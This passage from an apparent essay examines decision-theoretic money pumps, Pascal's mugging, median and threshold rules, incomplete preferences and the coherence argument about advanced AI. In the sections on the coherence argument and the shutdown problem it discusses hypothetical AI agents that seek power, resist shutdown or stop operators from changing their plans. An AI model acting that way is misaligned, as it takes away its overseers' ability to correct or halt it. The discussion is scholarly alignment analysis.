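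Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show how this can lead to a certain loss. Lin values every extra dollar equally, without limit, and owns a ticket for the game. A stranger across town offers her a ticket for a separate game with the same rules, plus $100, in exchange for hers. She spends $50 on the journey. At the door she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have lost the $50 whatever the other ticket had won.

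Armstrong's agent has unbounded utility in heavily mugged universes, so it could lose in this way too. His proof that an unlosing agent always has an acceptable option also assumes that there is a best option on the menu under every utility function. If some expected utilities are undefined, there may be no best option.

His restatement in traditional terms has a further problem because the agent can't be certain which kind of universe it is in. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it will face endless muggings. Its utility is unbounded in that universe, so the threat to 3^^^^3 people is still enormous when divided by a billion. A true maximiser of this function would pay the first mugger. To avoid this, the agent has to ignore small chances of being in a heavily mugged universe, and the restatement doesn't explain this treatment of tiny probabilities.

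### Judging a policy by its median

Armstrong tried a different approach in *Median utility rather than mean?* (September 2015). A median maximiser compares every complete policy it could follow and chooses the one with the best median result, which is the level that outcomes meet or exceed half the time and meet or fall below half the time. This is a single ultra-choice, as described earlier.

This agent refuses the mugger because the threat is almost certainly empty, so the median result of refusing is that nobody dies and the agent keeps $5. It can also value the St Petersburg game, which has a median even though its average is infinite. The agent starts to pay when it faces enough independent muggings. If each threat has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being genuine, the chance that at least one is genuine passes 50% at about 690 billion muggings. Beyond that, the agent pays just enough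 muggers to keep the risk from the others below 50%.

Ranking options by their medians satisfies completeness and transitivity but violates continuity and independence. For example, a 60% chance of $10 has a median of $10, so the agent prefers it to a certain $5. Now suppose the agent has only a 60% chance of receiving whichever option it chooses. The first option becomes a 36% chance of $10, with a median of zero, and the second becomes a 60% chance of $5, with a median of $5, so the agent now prefers the second.

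Armstrong himself raised the obvious problem that a median maximiser would never wear a seatbelt. Suppose each car journey carries a one-in-a-million risk of a death that a seatbelt would prevent, and someone will make 400,000 journeys. Without a seatbelt, she has about a 33% chance of dying this way. That is below half, so the median result is that she survives and never has the bother of buckling up.

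Armstrong called this ridiculous but replied that nobody decides whether to wear a seatbelt in isolation. People also cross roads, walk near the edges of tall buildings and decide whether to smoke. The combined risk of death would exceed 50%, so the agent would have to take precautions against many of these dangers, though it would still accept a total risk just under 50%. He argued that adding serious and minor injuries would make the agent more careful, and that with enough varied choices the median would move close to the average.

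I don't think this fixes the rule. One commenter described a policy with three possible outcomes: one pony, two ponies, or the conversion of the universe into paperclips. The median outcome is one pony. A rule that ignores the mugger's threat because it is unlikely will also ignore disasters that are much more likely. Armstrong suggested adding hypothetical choices to make the agent take rare events seriously.

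### Can an agent simply ignore tiny probabilities?

A less drastic rule is to treat probabilities below some small threshold as zero. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek defends the related view that rational agents may ignore outlandish possibilities. Kosonen shows that an agent with a threshold violates continuity and independence, and that a trader can exploit it.

In this example, the agent treats any chance below 1% as zero, a threshold far too high for real use but one that makes the arithmetic easy. The agent holds a ticket with a 1.5% chance of winning $100. If it wins, a trader will offer to swap the $100 for a 50% chance of $1,000, and the agent will accept. Knowing this, it regards its ticket as a 0.75% chance of $1,000, which is below the threshold and so worth nothing. The trader now offers to cancel the later swap for $1. The agent values a 1.5% chance of $100 at $1.50,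 so it pays. It could have kept that chance for free by declining the swap if it won.

One of several defences Kosonen considers is for the agent to plan to decline the swap and stick to that plan. This works here, but in a version with losses it commits the agent to accepting, say, a 49% chance of something terrible and otherwise a trivial gain, when it could have been certain of neither gaining nor losing anything. Another defence is a rule against paying more for a plan that is available for less, which is close to Armstrong's idea of avoiding pointless losses. The trader can get around this rule by changing the odds slightly, so that the plan the agent pays for is no longer identical to the free one.

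A strict unlosing agent would do better. If more cash is always better, no utility function justifies paying to remove an option, so the agent would refuse to pay the $1 in either version. But its later choices would gradually remove the threshold. If it wins and prefers a 50% chance of $1,000 to a certain $100, it must from then on prefer a 0.75% chance of $1,000 to a 1.5% chance of $100. To keep refusing the mugger, it would need a utility function that limits how bad his threat can be.

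*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates the drawback of such a limit with a story about a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and then keeps offering further trades. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and the probability by 0.999, which looks like an obvious improvement. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years, with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

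Every theory therefore leads to one of three unattractive conclusions. Under a reckless theory, an agent should give up any certain good for a tiny chance of something vast. Under a timid theory, the agent should sometimes reject an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The third is that transitivity fails, so each trade is an improvement but the last ticket is no better than the first. Timid theories can also make the best choice depend on events in remote parts of the universe that the agent can't affect, and reckless theories conflict with plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another.

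The mugging is a threat, so the mirror image of this problem applies. An agent that refuses because its utility has a lower bound must, beyond some point, treat further suffering as barely making things worse. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially hard to believe, since extra years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad as they add up. Kosonen adds that if the value of an outcome depends on the sum of everyone's well-being, a bounded theory can recommend options that are better for nobody and worse for some. Armstrong's forward-thinking agent is timid when it expects few muggings and reckless when it expects many, so it faces both sets of objections, and a small change in its forecast can change which set applies.

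## Must an AI agent that avoids exploitation maximise expected utility?

Money pumps also play a part in predictions about advanced AI. Omohundro, Yudkowsky and others used them to support what is now called the coherence argument:

1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to follow dominated plans unless some utility function represents it as an expected utility maximiser. (A dominated plan is worse than another available plan by the agent's own standards.)
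2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents won't follow dominated plans.
3. So some utility function will represent each of these agents as an expected utility maximiser.

People who use the argument often add that such maximisers will probably seek power and resist being shut down.

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley denied the first premise. He went through the theorems that people had cited for it and concluded that none of them supports it:

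| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that obey certain axioms fit expected utility | They don't mention dominated plans |
| Dutch book arguments about belief | Beliefs that break the rules of probability expose an agent to a sure loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | It concerns only beliefs |
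| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some suitable probabilities | It assumes completeness and transitivity |

Money-pump arguments concern dominated plans, but they need extra assumptions about how agents choose. Thornley found that Omohundro had overlooked completeness, the axiom that an agent's preferences have no gaps. Gustafsson does argue for completeness, and his arguments for the other three axioms of expected utility theory depend on it. If an agent can have gaps in its preferences without being open to exploitation, his arguments for all four axioms are in doubt.

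### The egg, the album and the dollar

Thornley's example of a gap is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An agent that is indifferent between them will choose the egg if it comes with a dollar. An agent with incomplete preferences may still have no preference, because adding a dollar doesn't make the two easier to compare.

The agent prefers the egg with a dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A), and has no preference between the album (B) and either of them. It starts with A+, swaps it for B, and then swaps B for A. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it has lost a dollar for nothing.

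Thornley's remedy is that the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The agent gave up A+ at the first swap, so it can't take A at the second and keeps the album.

The rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance, and it can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose it has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. If it prefers X to Y, the rule requires it to take Z. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then it would prefer X to both, and would have foreseen this and taken X.

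Armstrong's procedure also blocks the second swap if U contains only functions that rank A+ above A. The first swap leaves only functions with u(B) ≥ u(A+). The second swap would require u(A) ≥ u(B), and therefore u(A) ≥ u(A+), which no function in U satisfies.

Armstrong accepted that an agent that never loses pointlessly makes the same decisions as some expected utility maximiser. Thornley denies that such an agent has to be representable as a maximiser. Both can be right, because Armstrong's claim concerns the choices an agent actually makes, while Thornley's concerns what it would choose in every situation. If an agent swaps A+ for B and then stops, its choices fit any utility function with u(B) ≥ u(A+). But with no history, it might have chosen either option from A+ and B, and either from A and B. No utility function represents this agent, because one that permits all of those choices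 must give A+, B and A the same utility, although the agent prefers A+ to A.

Armstrong's claim needs a qualification when preferences have gaps. Let B+ be the album plus a dollar, and suppose that every offer comes as a surprise. The agent swaps A+ for B, B for B+, and B+ for A+. Thornley's rule allows the last swap because the agent doesn't like A+ less than anything it has turned down. The agent is back where it started and has lost nothing. But if it were maximising a utility function u at each swap, the first swap would imply u(B) ≥ u(A+) and the last would imply u(A+) ≥ u(B+), which together contradict its preference for B+ over B. Armstrong's procedure would make it keep B+. An agent can therefore avoid loss even when no utility function fits each of its swaps. A utility function can still fit the series as a whole if we look only at where it ends, since a maximiser that foresaw all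 three offers and ranked A+ highest could have made the same swaps.

### Does planning ahead fill the gaps?

Sami Petersen developed Thornley's idea in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. At each point the agent uses its current preferences to find the acceptable plans, first removing every plan it likes less than another, then every plan it regards as exactly as good as one it has removed. If several plans remain, it can pick any that didn't rank below another plan at an earlier point. In the example, the agent may plan to end with A+ or with B. If it reaches B, keeping B and taking A are both acceptable then, but A ranked below A+ at the start, so it keeps B.

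Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never chooses a dominated plan. The agent's preferences may be incomplete and intransitive, but they can't contain a cycle with a strict preference in it. This condition holds exactly when some complete and transitive ranking agrees with all the agent's existing preferences. Armstrong's agent, however, can start with cycles and remove them as it goes.

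The proofs cover agents that reconsider their favourite plan at each step and agents that reason backwards from the end. When chance is involved, the proofs for the first kind also assume that the odds of an event don't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

The worry is that an agent following such a rule will gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls trammelling. He gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay when it set off.

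Surprises are harder to handle. If the agent expects only a choice between A+ and B, takes B, and is then unexpectedly offered A, the rule makes it choose B over A even though it has no preference between them. Petersen proves a limit on this effect for cases without chance events. If the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none from different groups, then at least one option from each group stays open, however many choices the agent faces. With eggs in one group and albums in the other, the agent never has to decide whether the best egg beats the best album. This is why Thornley's rule let it go back from B+ to A+.

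John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Petersen had merely moved all the trammelling to the start, since the agent picks a plan at time zero and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. This matters for the shutdown problem, the problem of building a capable AI that doesn't try to control whether its shutdown button is pressed. Thornley hopes to solve it with an agent that has no preference between being shut down earlier and later. Wentworth feared that such an agent might pick a plan in which someone presses the button, and then stop its operators from changing that.

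Petersen replied that picking B from A, A+ and B doesn't reveal a preference for B, because the agent might pick A+ if it faced the same choice again. He agreed that having several acceptable plans isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and said that other parts of Thornley's proposal are also needed.

The two largely agree about what the agent does. If a developer runs many copies from the same starting point, some may end with the egg and others with the album, and an observer can then see that the agent differs from a maximiser. A single agent that plans its whole life at once starts only once, and after that an observer may be unable to tell it from a maximiser, much like Armstrong's agent after its ultra-choice.

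### Can an agent do better by completing its preferences?

A different argument is that gaps in an agent's preferences are wasteful even if nobody exploits them. Wentworth and David Lorell made it in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), with the example of two people sharing a pizza. John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least of the three and David likes it most, so as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. Each can veto trades. John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. If both agree beforehand to give up those vetoes, they can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni.

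The same thing can happen with the egg and the album. Suppose the agent starts with A or B, each with a 50% chance. If it has A, someone offers it B. If it has B, someone offers it A+. An agent that refuses every trade it doesn't strictly prefer ends up with:

- A half the time and B half the time.

An agent that commits in advance to accepting both trades ends up with:

- B half the time and A+ half the time.

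Both agents have the same chance of getting the album, but the second gets a dollar with every egg. As in Unnamed's example, the loss does not show up in any single history.

If the agent starts with A only a quarter of the time, accepting every trade would make the album much less likely. It can avoid this by always swapping A for B, but swapping B for A+ only a third of the time. It then gets B with probability 1/4 + (3/4 × 2/3) = 3/4, as before, and A+ the rest of the time. Wentworth and Lorell generalise this method. If an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them, it can gain by randomly choosing how to fill the gaps in its preferences. They conclude that agents have an incentive to complete their preferences, and that incomplete preferences are therefore an unreliable basis for AI safety.

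The conclusion depends on what the agent does when it has no preference. Their agent always refuses to trade, whereas Thornley's can choose either way. An agent that compares whole plans, as Petersen proposes, would notice that refusing every trade is dominated and could accept both trades without deciding that an album is better than an egg. Its behaviour here would fit a complete ranking, but it wouldn't have to follow that ranking in unrelated choices.

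*Why Not Subagents?* also lists several weak points in the argument. The pizza eaters ignore the future while trading but plan for it when they sign the contract. They also have to agree about which offers are likely and manage to reach a bargain. Wentworth and Lorell presented the argument as a sketch for others to make rigorous.

### Is it rational to let the past count?

Gustafsson argues that preference gaps are irrational. He accepts that the simple egg-and-album pump doesn't force a loss, since the agent can always keep the album. He therefore constructs a pump that does, assuming that a rational agent considers only the options still open to it.

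Suppose the agent has the egg and some cash, and a few dollars never settle its choice between egg and album. It knows that a dealer will make up to four offers, and that accepting any of them ends the dealing:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If the agent refuses all four offers, it keeps the egg for free. But it reasons backwards from the fourth offer, which it might accept or refuse because it has no preference between the egg and the album minus a dollar. Refusing the third offer therefore risks getting the album for $1 when it could have had it for nothing, and can't lead to anything it prefers to the album. So it would accept the third offer. At the second, it might pay $2 or wait for the album. Refusing the first therefore risks paying $2 instead of $1, and again can't lead to anything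 it prefers. So it accepts the first offer and pays $1 for an egg it already owns.

An agent that follows Thornley's rule avoids exploitation. It knows that it won't pay $1 for the album after refusing it for free, and that it won't pay $2 for the egg after refusing to pay $1. It can safely refuse the first two offers and end up with either the egg or the album for free.

Such an agent lets its past affect its present choice, which is an old idea in decision theory. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended "resolute choice", in which an agent carries out the plan it adopted even if it would have chosen differently without a plan. The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that risks an agent has already borne can properly affect what it does next. More recently, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* made a similar point against Gustafsson's assumption that only the remaining options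 matter.

Gustafsson distinguishes six forms of resolute choice and rejects them all. Under the one closest to Thornley's rule, an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. He grants that this would block his money pump if rationality required it, but he doesn't see why rationality would. By the fourth offer, the agent can no longer get the album for free, and that missed chance is a sunk cost. The agent has no preference between the egg and the album minus a dollar, so deviating from the plan doesn't seem irrational.

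Gustafsson's reply to another form applies more directly to Armstrong. In this form, an agent avoids a pump by changing its preferences to match its plan, as Armstrong's agent does when it revises P after each choice. Gustafsson argues that if an agent has to change its preferences to escape a pump, something was wrong with the original ones. Armstrong could agree, since he never claimed that his agent's original preferences were rational.

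Being resolute is harder when the agent strictly prefers to deviate. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, consider people who would rather bet on an urn known to be half red than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they have to bet on. These people can have complete preferences, but there is always some claim for which learning whether it is true will reverse one of their preferences, whatever the answer. They will pay to avoid learning the answer and then acting on it. They could keep their money by planning to ignore the reversal, but they would then have to turn down something they prefer at the time, which Thornley's agent never has to do.

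Gustafsson's objection also matters less for AI than for the theory of rationality. The second premise of the coherence argument is a prediction that advanced agents will avoid dominated plans. If developers can build an agent that avoids them by remembering what it turned down, the agent will avoid the loss whether or not its reasons are rationally justified.

### What does it mean to be a maximiser?

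The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a different problem, which would remain even if all the theorems existed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour fits a utility function that ranks that exact history above all others. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a 2021 reply to Shah by Katja Grace, gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which maximises expected utility if its utility function gives the highest value to those twitches. The coherence argument's conclusion therefore rules out no behaviour, and doesn't imply that an AI will seek power.

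As with Armstrong's U, we can avoid this problem by assuming that the agent cares only about what it ends up with. One reply to Shah is that training justifies this assumption, because developers usually reward results, and a system that wastes resources going in circles will score badly. This is a plausible reason to expect AI systems to care about outcomes, but it depends on how people train them, which no coherence theorem could establish.

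Even an agent that cares about outcomes may not want to become a maximiser. The agent in *Agents that don't become maximisers*, described earlier, wants an average between 4 and 6, so a higher average is sometimes worse for it. Armstrong contrasted it with a satisficer, which only wants to reach some minimum and can therefore turn itself into a maximiser without giving anything up. But Armstrong's agent isn't necessarily stable. If its three actions produce 0, 4 and 11, and it learns that only 0 and 4 are left, it can no longer reach its range. It would have done better to commit beforehand to a policy with an average of 5. Armstrong said in the comments that agents of this kind will usually change themselves into something else very quickly. He also doubted that they would be safer than maximisers, since they could combine an extreme plan with deliberate inefficiency to bring the average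 down.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues measured how consistent language models' preferences are by asking the models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitting utility functions to the answers. The larger models gave more consistent answers, with fewer cycles. Separate questions like these can reveal the preferences a model brings to a new conversation, which correspond to P before Armstrong's agent has made any decisions, but not what the model would do if it remembered its earlier choices. A model whose separate answers form a cycle might still refuse to complete the loop in a series of trades, and a model with few cycles might still lose a dollar on the egg and the album. Researchers also can't tell indifference from a gap in a model's preferences by asking it to choose between an egg and an album, unless they add a dollar to one side and ask again.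 To test for unlosing behaviour, they would have to make the offers one after another in a single conversation and see whether the model refuses the swap that completes the loss.
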